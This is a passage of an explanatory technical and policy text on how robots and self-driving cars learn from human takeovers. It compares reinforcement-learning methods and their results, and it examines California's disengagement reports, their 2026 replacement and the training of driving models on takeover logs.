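Reinforcement learning also assigns some of the blame for a takeover to earlier actions. Suppose a car makes five decisions a second, and a penalty counts for 5% less with each step further into the future. The action just before the takeover is worth −1. If the car pulled up close to a cyclist ten steps earlier, and doing so always leads to a takeover, that action is worth −0.95¹⁰, or about −0.60. If it leads to a takeover only half the time, it is worth −0.30. The learner can therefore trace the takeover to a decision made two seconds before anyone reacted, as long as the log also contains drives in which the car kept its distance.

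The theory behind *RLIF* depends on supervisors being more likely to intervene when the machine's action is bad. If they are, a learner with enough data can find the best policy even when the corrections are poor, whereas a learner that imitates the corrections copies their faults. If supervisors intervened at random, every policy would incur the same average intervention penalty per step, so the learner could not use the penalty to choose between actions.

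On simulated tasks such as walking robots and a robotic hand, *RLIF* did two to three times as well on average as the best variant of DAgger, and its lead grew as the expert got worse. The researchers also used it on a real robot arm with a person supervising. The simulated results are a doubtful guide to how *RLIF* would work with people. The main simulated supervisor followed the threshold gate described earlier and intervened about 95% of the time when the machine's action fell far enough short, so the timing of its interventions carried a lot of information about how good each action was.

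People's timing seems to be less informative, judging by the eight supervisors described earlier. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that *RLIF*, with four people supervising the robots, failed to learn one simulated task within 8,000 steps and another within 12,000. It might have succeeded with more time.

### High and low values for the two actions

In Proxy Value Propagation, which they first published in 2023, Peng and colleagues assign a value to both the human's action and the machine's overridden proposal. At every step under human control, a neural network that estimates action values learns to minimise

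(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, machine's action) + 1)²

The method pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. These are called proxy values because neither number measures anything in the world.

Most of the log has no such labels, because nobody intervened. For those steps, and for the labelled ones too, the network also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ × highest Q in the next state)²

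This is ordinary Q-learning with a reward of zero. With γ = 0.95, an action that leads directly to a state where the best action has a value of 1 gets a value of 0.95, and the action before that gets about 0.90. The labels thus spread to states where the supervisor did nothing.

By these formulas alone, a car could learn to value situations that lead to a takeover. The human's action at the start of a takeover is worth +1, so the machine's previous action, which led to that state, is worth 0.95. Driving that never comes near a takeover has no labelled action to derive its value from, so its value moves towards 0. HAIM-DRL's drift towards the road edge, described earlier, had a similar cause.

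The network may work against this by also giving low values to actions that resemble the overridden ones, and the 2025 version of the method does so by training the policy to imitate the human's actions directly. Peng and colleagues used that version on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. One task was to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of the robot. The other was to follow a person at a distance. With a person supervising, training took no more than 15 minutes and used no task reward or earlier training.

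They compared it with other methods in a driving simulator, where a program played the expert. The program took over whenever its own policy gave the car's action a probability below 0.05. The new version needed less expert control than the original method, and completed more of the task than Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), described in the previous section. But because the program took over whenever the car did something the program was unlikely to do itself, the car could get −1 for sensibly slowing down where the program would have changed lanes. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods learn from an expert who insists on their own way of driving, which many human supervisors don't do.

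### Extending a takeover into the next second

After a takeover, the machine never reaches the states it was heading for, so the log contains no corrections for them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that fills this gap. Once a second, it predicts where the machine will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor takes over, the learner records a preference for the supervisor's action over the machine's in the current state and in the first L predicted states.

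Suppose a supervisor brakes when a car is 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 22 km/h. With L = 4, the learner also infers that braking would have been better than holding speed at 11.4, 10.8, 10.2 and 9.6 metres. It trains the policy by minimising

−log σ(β log π(human's action | s) − β log π(machine's action | s))

for each recorded pair. Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action, β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable relative to the machine's. A second term trains the policy to imitate the human in the states where the takeover really happened.

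The choice of L involves a trade-off. If it is too small, the data leave out the dangerous states that the machine will reach when it drives alone. If it is too large, the labels become wrong, because the supervisor might have steered instead of braking at 6 metres. Cai and colleagues prove that, when β is small, the gap between the machine's performance and the human's is at most of the order of

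√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the assumed preferences depart from the true ones, and δ_dist measures the mismatch between the states in the data and those the machine visits. A longer horizon raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist. In the driving simulator, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. The best horizon was therefore only 0.4 seconds. For a robot arm fitting a ring over a peg, they used six steps.

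In the main test, a human expert supervised simulated driving for 10,000 steps per training run, which took 12 minutes with the new method.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 46% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 52% | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 69% | 1% |

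The human expert succeeded 95% of the time. EIL did much worse than its success with a model car would suggest. The model car chose among 64 fixed manoeuvres, while this car had continuous steering and acceleration, which are less suited to EIL's comparisons between actions.

Cai and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using a program as the supervisor. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the preference pairs and 36% when the policy instead imitated the supervisor's action in the predicted states. This suggests that the supervisor's action was often wrong for those later states but still better than the machine's, so comparing the two actions was safer than imitating the supervisor's.

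The program took over when the forecast contained a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. It therefore based its takeovers on the same forecast that the method learns from, so the 81% is probably optimistic. The trial with a human is better evidence, though it also took place in simulation. The display also changes the supervisor's decision, because a person who sees the planned path can object to it instead of to a guess about what the car will do. This reduces one ambiguity in interpreting a stop. But a forecast that repeats one action will mislead the supervisor if the car was about to change course.

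### Adding takeovers to a task reward

Unlike the methods so far, HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a task reward. The robot earns the reward for completing the task, and takeovers supply examples of how to complete it. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), each step under human control goes into two datasets, one for the robot's experience and one for demonstrations. Training draws on both, which gives human steps extra weight.

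This approach judges the human's actions during a takeover by their results, rather than giving takeovers a fixed meaning. An action's estimated value rises if it tends to end in success and falls if it tends to end in failure, so poor corrections do less harm than they would under imitation. However, somebody has to define success, and the reward leaves out anything the supervisor wanted that the definition doesn't cover.

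The method can also need a lot of human help. When Lin and colleagues trained it on five tasks with a real robot arm, it reached an average success rate of 84% with a human intervention rate of 54%. For folding a towel, the intervention rate was 77%. Their system reached 90% success with a human intervention rate of 0.8%, because automatic controllers provided nearly all the assistance. This saves labour but removes most of the information about when a person would have objected.

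Q-OIL also keeps a task reward, and its bonus for steps under human control speeds up early learning. Before the robot first succeeds, its value estimates are close to 0 for every action, so even a bonus of 0.1 raises the estimate for the human's action above the others.

A bonus can also reward the mistake that caused the takeover. Suppose a robot can reach for a peg carefully and succeed 90% of the time. Or it can rush and fumble the peg, so that a person takes over for ten steps, after which the robot succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1, each human step earns a bonus of 0.1, and later rewards count in full. Reinforcement-learning systems of this kind use a *critic*, a network that estimates action values, to train the policy. A single critic adds up everything that follows an action:

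- Reaching carefully is worth 0.9.
- Rushing is worth 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.6.

A bonus meant for the human's actions would teach the robot to fumble. A critic's estimate of an action's value depends partly on the value of the next state, so the bonus passes backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that made the person step in.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward, so it values rushing at 0.6. The optimistic critic, which trains the policy, estimates

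task reward + bonus + γ × the task critic's value of the next state

Rushing itself earns no bonus, and the value of the state it leads to comes from the task critic, so the optimistic critic also gives rushing 0.6. The human's first action after the fumble gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The bonus therefore affects which action looks best after a takeover has begun, but doesn't make causing a takeover attractive.

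In a small grid world, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that with a single critic the bonus spread to every state the machine had visited, and the machine got stuck on its way to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, a single critic performed worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The supervisor in the robot tasks was also simulated, but the reason a single critic fails doesn't depend on how realistic the supervisor is. The separation isn't perfect, because a neural network that raises the value of one action also tends to raise the values of similar ones.

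The clearest test of the bonus used two-armed robots and a pretrained policy. Like Q-OIL, the comparison method combined a task reward with imitation of the corrections, but it gave no bonus. After training, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the comparison method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, and the comparison method did so in three of ten. People controlled the robot for 18% of the steps in the backpack task with Q-OIL and 25% with the comparison method, and for 11% and 24% in the coffee bean task.

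### Corrections of mixed quality

Poor corrections are a bigger problem with humanoid robots. In *ROVE*, a supervisor pauses the robot, and an operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset tries to match its pose before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the robot's hand back. A policy trained to imitate all the operator's actions did worse than the initial policy.

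*ROVE* compares its method with RECAP, a 2025 method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence for training large pretrained policies on their own experience. RECAP's critic estimates whether each short sequence of actions was better than usual for the situation. The policy then trains on all the sequences, each labeled good or bad, so that an operator can request good ones when the policy runs. According to *ROVE*, RECAP counts human corrections as good without checking them against the critic.

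*ROVE* splits each episode into the robot's own run, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. The reward is −1 at most steps, and −500 when the robot fails or when the adaptation ends. If the operator finishes the task 60 steps after the adaptation ends, the state at the start of the recovery has a value of about −60, but every earlier state in the episode has a value of −560 or less. The penalty keeps the operator's success from making the robot's mistake look good. Q-OIL solves the same problem with a second critic.

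The critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose operators recover from the same position in 60 steps half the time and in 200 steps the other half. An ordinary critic would value the position at the average, −130. One that weighs better-than-expected outcomes nine times as heavily as worse ones would value it at −74, closer to what a good operator can do. This helps when the log contains many clumsy corrections, but the critic would overvalue the position if the 60-step recoveries were due to luck, such as the object falling into a convenient place.

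Only sequences that the critic places in the top 30% count as good, whoever was in control. Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread into a toaster. On average, *ROVE* did better than the researchers' own version of RECAP. In a version with a longer planning horizon, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation to the start of the takeover lowered success at erasing from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials per setting, that is a difference of three trials, so the best place for the penalty is still uncertain.

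Another way to handle poor corrections is to stop following them once the machine has something better. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, train a robot arm on a task reward and add a preference term that pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the one the human overrode. In states where people intervened, the strength of that pull is trained towards

σ(Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

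so it weakens when the critic thinks the policy has caught up. Elsewhere, the method pushes the strength towards zero. The formula never lets go completely, though. If the two actions are equally good, σ(0) is still 50%. If values lie between 0 and 1, as a single reward of 1 for success would suggest, the strength can range only from 27% to 73%. (A bonus for varied behaviour, which the method also uses, could widen that range.)

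One of the three tasks, pressing a bell, shows what a preference adds to a task reward. The robot earned a reward of 1 for pressing the bell, however it approached. Operators intervened when the arm came in at an unsafe angle, because it had to press from above to avoid tipping the bell over. The robot learned to come from above with the preference term, but tended to rush in sideways without it. HIL-SERL also pressed the bell in 98% of its final trials, so success rate alone would hardly distinguish a policy that satisfies the supervisor from one that doesn't.

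On the harder tasks, Mo and colleagues report success rates of 70% for pushing a ball and 68% for moving a sandbag, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. They also tested coarse corrections, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, a method that relies more on imitating the corrections. A preference between two actions can still hold when the correction is coarse, because it requires only that the human's action was better than the robot's.

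### Predicting where a person would take over

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use takeovers as warnings about situations. Their method, WHIRL, trains a network to predict the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. It penalises each action the policy chooses by 0.4 times that probability, and adds penalties for a likely end to the episode and for uncertainty. The prediction applies in every state, so one takeover can affect the robot's behaviour wherever the network predicts a similar risk.

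Yin and colleagues keep WHIRL's takeover prediction out of the critic because it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If it entered the critic, those habits would alter the estimated value of everything leading up to the takeover. Q-OIL also keeps its bonus out of the critic. The two ideas don't conflict, because WHIRL penalises moving towards a state where a takeover is likely, while Q-OIL rewards what the person does after a takeover has begun.

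The experiments tested WHIRL on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. The comparison method used takeovers and a task reward but made no predictions. One operator supervised every training run, and there was one run for each combination of task and method.

| Task | Success without predictions | Success with WHIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
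| Pick and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, place an object inside, close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Yin and colleagues call the first three improvements statistically significant, but for all three, that holds only in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. In a two-sided test, the p-value would be about 0.052 for each of the first two, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.015 for pick and place. Neither test accounts for chance variation between training runs, which can't be measured from a single run.

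By the end of training on the drawer, the operator was controlling 1.8% of recent steps with WHIRL, compared with 11.3% without the predictions. The operator knew which method was running, which could have affected the decision to step in. To limit this, the operator followed a fixed rule and took over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. As a result, the network can learn to predict only those two failures, rather than everything the operator disliked.

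### One takeover under eight methods

Suppose a supervisor takes over a car and brakes as it is about to pass within 80 centimetres of a cyclist. The same few rows of the log lead to different conclusions depending on the method used.

| Method | Machine's last action before the takeover | Close pass that the human overrode | Human's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLIF* | Worth −1 | No conclusion | Reward of 0, like any uninterrupted step |
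| Proxy Value Propagation | Inherits value from the next state | Worth −1 | Worth +1 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | No conclusion | Worse than braking, now and in the next few predicted states | Better than passing in all those states |
| HIL-SERL | Depends on the task reward that follows | No conclusion | Depends on the task reward that follows |
| Q-OIL | Depends on the task reward, without the bonus | No conclusion | Gets a small bonus |
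| *ROVE* | Part of a run that ends in a large penalty | No conclusion | Good if the critic ranks it highly |
| *OHP-RL* | Depends on the task reward that follows | Something to move away from | Something to move towards, less so as the policy improves |
| WHIRL | Led to a state where takeovers are likely | No conclusion | Depends on the task reward that follows |

A method that learns more from each takeover also learns more from takeovers unrelated to the machine's behaviour. If the supervisor braked only because the turning for home was just ahead, *RLIF* would still penalise the approach to the cyclist, and Proxy Value Propagation would still give the pass a low value. HIL-SERL would learn nothing about the pass, but it would also learn nothing if the supervisor had braked out of fear for the cyclist, unless the task reward included the cyclist's safety.

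Adding *RLIF*'s penalty to Q-OIL's bonus would be consistent, because the two apply to different rows of the table. Adding the penalty to Proxy Value Propagation would create a conflict over the action before the takeover, whose value *RLIF* lowers and Proxy Value Propagation may raise.

### The same methods in other hands

Most of these results come from the people who designed the winning method, and a method's results vary widely when others run it. HIL-SERL averaged 84% in Lin and colleagues' tests but only 16% on Mo and colleagues' sandbag task. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' trial with four participants, it failed to learn at all in the time allowed. The tasks and training times differed, so these figures don't contradict one another, but a method that learns slowly can seem not to work if training is short.

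The choice of simulated supervisor can also affect which method does better in a comparison. HIL-SERL did better when simulated interventions came at random and worse when they followed the quality of single actions. Q-OIL's simulations used a supervisor fitted to recordings of eight people, which is a better basis than an invented rule. But the same team chose the supervisor's rule and designed the method after studying those recordings, so its trials with real participants and robots are stronger evidence.

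In those trials, a single person supervised Q-OIL's three tasks on a one-armed robot, and one operator supervised WHIRL. Using the same operator makes comparisons between methods fair, but it can't show how well a method works when supervisors disagree. Yin and colleagues note that their network learns one operator's threshold for taking over and may need recalibration for someone much more or less cautious. If a cautious operator and a less cautious one shared a robot, the network's predictions would fall somewhere between their thresholds, and a designer looking at the combined log could mistake the result for a preference that neither operator has.

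## What disengagement reports of test vehicles measure

Differences between supervisors' thresholds also affect any count of how often people take over. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their *disengagements*, meaning switches from automated to human control, and made the counts public. Journalists and campaigners often divided a company's test miles by its disengagements and treated the result as a score. In April 2026, the state replaced these reports with other measures.

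### Two decisions behind every reported event

A safety driver sits behind the wheel while a test car drives itself. In its *Order to Adopt*, the text of its 2026 rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles expects this person to watch the road, supervise the car and its software, and be able to take control at any time. Safety drivers aren't typical motorists. The state has required them to have special training, three years' driving experience and a nearly clean record, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

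Under the old reporting rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement with a safety driver on board counted only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. Once a year, the company had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month. For each disengagement, it also had to give the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

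Under this wording, a driver who braked to avoid hitting a cyclist had a disengagement to report, but one who took the wheel to turn into the depot did not. A driver who brakes because the car is about to pass a cyclist at 80 centimetres is harder to classify, because someone has to judge whether safe operation required it. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures that the state left each company to determine what a disengagement was. An event therefore entered the public count only if the driver decided to take over and the company then classified the takeover as a disengagement.

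The company's decision may have excluded most disengagements from the reports. In Waymo's 2020 safety study, described earlier, the 29 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of disengagements. Waymo's operators must therefore have disengaged more than 29,000 times in 6.1 million miles, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) gives Waymo's reported figure for California in 2018 as one disengagement every 11,000 miles. The differences in roads and periods are unlikely to explain this fifty-fold gap.

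### The last reporting period

Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That was about twice the previous year's 4.5 million. Most of the growth came from driverless testing, which rose from 552,895 miles (SCVNews) to 4.192 million (the Assembly's paper). Testing with a safety driver rose from 3.9 million miles to at least 4.8 million.

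The campaign group Consumer Watchdog published these figures for Waymo and two other developers, Zoox and Nuro:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The mileages total 4.7 million, so they probably exclude driverless testing. Including it would raise a company's score by adding miles in which no safety driver could step in.

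The DMV's announcement doesn't separate disengagements started by drivers from those started by cars. For the 2022 and 2023 reports, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers started 86% on average. (ADS stands for automated driving system.) When a car starts the handover itself, the event shows what its software could detect about its own limits, and nothing about what a person wanted. So at most 86% of these disengagements could be evidence of a driver's judgement.

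A high share of driver-started disengagements is also ambiguous, because drivers may be cautious or the software may be bad at detecting its own faults. The U.S. Department of Transportation found that some drivers had disengaged purely out of caution. It also found that companies described disengagements differently, which makes it hard to add up causes across companies.

### Why the score compares companies badly

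Consumer Watchdog used the figures to criticise a planned robotaxi service that relies on Nuro's technology. The DMV says it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. Zoox's score is 94 times Nuro's. Some of that gap may well reflect better technology, but the reports can't show how much.

Companies test on different roads, which makes their disengagement rates hard to compare. Suppose two companies run identical cars that need one takeover every 1,000 miles in cities and one every 20,000 on motorways. A company that does 90% of its testing in cities would report about 1,100 miles per disengagement, and one that does 90% on motorways would report about 6,900. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets from them.

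Companies also give their drivers different instructions. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* explains that companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, but what counts as a doubt varies between companies and between drivers. Suppose two identical cars each make 10 dangerous errors and 200 odd but harmless manoeuvres in 100,000 miles:

- Company A's drivers take over at any doubt. They catch all 10 errors and interrupt 100 of the harmless manoeuvres, which gives 909 miles per disengagement.
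- Company B's drivers wait until they are sure. They catch eight errors and interrupt nothing else, which gives 12,500 miles.

Company B scores almost 14 times better with the same car, even though its drivers let two dangerous errors go uncorrected. A company could improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its testing more dangerous.

Company A could also raise its figure to 10,000 miles per disengagement by deciding afterward that safe operation had required only 10 of its 110 takeovers. Simulations like Waymo's are a reasonable basis for such a decision, but outsiders can't check them from an annual summary.

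Even with identical roads and instructions, a rate estimated from a small number of disengagements is imprecise. If disengagements happen at random and at a steady rate, Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with a long-run average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles between disengagements.

The old rule also covered only testing, not commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, and the reports did not include much of that distance. If a company moves its easiest routes into commercial service and keeps testing on harder ones, its score can get worse even if its cars improve.

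### What California adopted in April 2026

The DMV's draft of April 2025 still included disengagement reports. A revised draft in December removed them, and the final rules took effect on 28 April 2026. These are the main reports that companies now have to make:

| Report | What a company has to report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person took over in response to a malfunction | Testing with a safety driver, and commercial cars that need a person ready to take over |
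| Immobilisation | A driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing |
| Miles driven | Total miles under each permit | Testing and commercial service |
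| Collision | Any crash that federal rules make reportable | Testing and commercial service |

Collision reports became compulsory immediately. The California DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare for the other test reports, and its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting. Commercial services report quarterly, and their first reports are due by 30 September. Since July, police have also been able to issue notices to companies for traffic violations by their cars, and the companies must forward the notices to the DMV.

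The system-failure report is the closest replacement for the disengagement report. It covers takeovers in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task" (essentially steering, braking, accelerating and responding to traffic). The company gives the time, coordinates and cause, but no longer has to say who started the takeover. It must report every such failure, even if the car avoids a crash in the company's simulations.

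The company still has to decide whether there was a malfunction. If a camera fails as the car approaches a cyclist and the driver takes over, the event clearly counts. But if every component works and the driver takes over because the software is steering the car past the cyclist at 80 centimetres, one company might call that a software fault, while another might say that the car drove as designed and the driver was nervous. Under the old rule, the company had to judge whether safety required the takeover, whereas it now has to judge whether the system malfunctioned, which depends less on what the driver thought of the car's behaviour.

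The braking rule leaves less to judgement, because sensors can measure speed and deceleration. But the safety driver still affects the count, because the rule covers braking by the automated system, and a driver who takes over early may prevent a hard stop that would have counted. A company with cautious drivers could therefore report fewer braking events than one whose drivers wait longer to take over.

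### The arguments over dropping the old count

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* largely accepts the industry's case. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, particularly during testing, so disengagements are less closely connected with safety than system failures or immobilisations. They also objected to the work of reporting events unrelated to safety. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports hadn't provided meaningful safety insights and that the new reports would show actual performance problems.

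However, the DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's text covered only technical failures and takeovers that safety required, so a purely routine takeover was never reportable. The objection has more force against precautionary takeovers, because a driver often can't know at the time whether one is necessary.

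*San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asks the DMV to set safety standards for five rates, including collisions, injuries and disengagements. It asks for mileage by area, road type and time of day, because all these rates vary with driving conditions. It also asks for the same reports from testing and commercial service, since many events are too rare to show up in a short period of testing.

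A 2024 bill would have required more detail about each disengagement, including its coordinates, its circumstances and who started it, according to the bill's text on LegiScan. Concerns about the timetable led to a veto, according to SFCTA.

The DMV extended mileage reporting to commercial services but didn't require a breakdown by place. In *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that this severely limits comparisons between driving environments. It also criticised the 35 mph threshold for braking reports, because very few of the city's streets have speed limits that high, even though more automated driving had taken place there than anywhere else in California. SFMTA supported collecting braking data but pointed out that a hard stop may be a good response to a sudden hazard or the result of failing to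 anticipate one.

The companies were right that the old count was a poor guide to safety. But much of the problem was missing information about roads, instructions and reporting decisions, which dropping the count doesn't provide. The new reports also omit most cases in which a driver disliked what a working car was doing, and those cases are the most relevant to what people want from a machine.

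### Counting takeovers and learning from them

A public count of disengagements can be useful even if drivers miss many errors, as long as drivers keep the same standard for intervening and the company keeps the same rule for what to report. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of town driving, a lower count may mean only that drivers have become more trusting. To get a meaningful trend, a regulator would therefore need stable instructions to drivers, a fixed reporting rule and some check that people followed both.

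Engineers may tell test drivers to be strict about cyclists one month and about lane changes the next. The takeover counts for those months then couldn't be meaningfully compared, but the takeovers could still be used to train a model if each log entry included the instruction in force, the car's planned path, the driver's correction and the reason for it. California has never routinely required reports to include the planned path or the correction. A report that gives only a location and "software issue" wouldn't show whether the driver wanted the car to slow down or to leave a cyclist more room.

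After a system failure, the DMV can request more data, including up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the failure and the steering and braking commands the car issued. This data would be much closer to a training record. But the DMV may not be able to request it for a close pass that the company attributed to a nervous driver rather than to a system failure.

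## Training driving models on takeover logs

Some cars, including the production vehicles that Ren and colleagues study, already record much of what an annual disengagement report leaves out. The researchers kept 11,162 one-minute takeover recordings with usable data from drives in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, about 36% of takeovers involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 34% involved lane changes, and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

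The easiest way to use a takeover log is to train the model to reproduce the path the car took, including the part the driver controlled. Ren and colleagues call this direct imitation. Direct imitation would also copy late corrections and needless takeovers, so their own method looks at the seconds before each takeover for a better path than the recorded one.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ten times a second, the driving model proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and starts to follow the one it rates highest. To retrain it, the researchers need a target path for every moment in the log. They start with the path the car took over the next six seconds, then look for alternatives.

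Some of the alternatives shift the driver's correction earlier. Let p(s) be the car's position s seconds from now, measured from where it is now. A correction shifted by Δ seconds is then

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. Suppose a car is closing on a cyclist at 22 km/h, and the log shows that the driver will brake 2.5 seconds from now. With a shift of two seconds, the braking starts after half a second, when the car is about 12 metres further from the cyclist. The method rejects a shifted path if its opening speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 m/s, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, since the car would have to change speed or direction abruptly to follow it.

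Shifting doesn't always give a usable path. If the driver was steering round a bend, making the same movement two seconds sooner may take the car off the road. The method therefore also uses the model's own 32 paths as candidates, along with three random variants of each, made by stretching or squeezing the whole path lengthwise and sideways. A path squeezed lengthwise by 30% covers 30% less distance in six seconds, so some variants amount to the same plan at a lower speed. With the recorded path, that makes 134 candidates.

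The car followed only one of these, so the log can't show how the others would have turned out. Ren and colleagues train a neural network, the scorer, to rank them. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to prefer the candidate closest to the path the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson counts for only a tenth as much, and the scorer also learns to mark the recorded path down by minimising

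log(1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives))

(The average gives extra weight to high scores.)

This formula treats the six seconds before a takeover as negative evidence, which penalizes part of the driver's correction along with the machine's driving. Four seconds before a takeover, for example, the recorded path consists of four seconds of the machine's driving and two of the driver's correction. The formula doesn't specify which alternative the driver would have preferred. The scorer has to learn that mostly from moments when nobody objected, on the assumption that the driving at those moments was good. An error that the supervisor missed will therefore count as good driving unless a takeover follows within six seconds. So will the driver's first few seconds at the wheel, when the steering may still be unsteady.

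The method replaces a training target only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path. In a sample of training batches, it replaced about a third of the eligible targets. The researchers then retrain the parts of the model that propose and choose paths, leaving the parts that detect objects unchanged. Retraining therefore probably can't help with takeovers caused by a failure to detect something.

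### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in 596 scenes from takeovers they had kept out of the training data. They used sensor recordings to rebuild each scene as a moving 3D reconstruction, from which they could generate what the car's cameras would have seen from a new position. The driving model could then choose its own course and respond to the resulting views, which is known as closed-loop testing. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, including checks for collisions with other road users, obstacles and curbs. These are the results for the 587 valid cases, with the published percentages converted into numbers of scenes passed.

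| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junctions | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turns across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

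Direct imitation helped overall, but it passed fewer scenes than the deployed model when another vehicle cut in, where a late reaction would matter most. The difference was five scenes out of 245, which could be chance. The full method did better than direct imitation in every category. In one scene, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and nearly stopped.

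The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. The sets of valid scenes differ slightly from those above.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5% |
| No random variants of the model's paths | 73.2% |
| Five random variants of each path instead of three | 78.6% |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 75.3% |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9% |
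| Recorded path before a takeover not marked down | 77.2% |
| Recorded path before a takeover treated as the preferred one | 76.3% |
| Target replaced whenever any candidate scores higher | 79.4% |

Nearly all the benefit of shifting came from the two longest shifts, 2 and 2.5 seconds, which are close to the average reaction times in takeover experiments. But without the random variants, the method did no better than direct imitation, even with all five shifts. The version that treated the recorded path as the preferred one also did worse than the full method, which suggests that drivers in these logs often didn't choose the best available response. Ren and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

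None of these tests involved new driving on real roads. In the reconstructions, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a driver behind can't brake when the retrained car slows down earlier. The scenes also all come from takeovers, so the results don't show whether retraining made the model worse at ordinary driving. When the scorer was tested on ordinary driving by experts, the path it chose was on average 1.6 metres from the expert's over six seconds, compared with 5 metres for a random choice. But it picked the closest candidate only 12% of the time.

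The deployed model passed 71% of the scenes without retraining, although the driver had taken over in each of the original drives. Many of those takeovers may not have been needed to prevent a crash, or the reconstruction may have left out whatever made the scene dangerous. Drivers may also have objected to something a collision check wouldn't detect, such as a close pass or a missed turning. The improvement from 71% to 82% is therefore evidence that the car would crash less often in simulation, but not that drivers would be happier with it.

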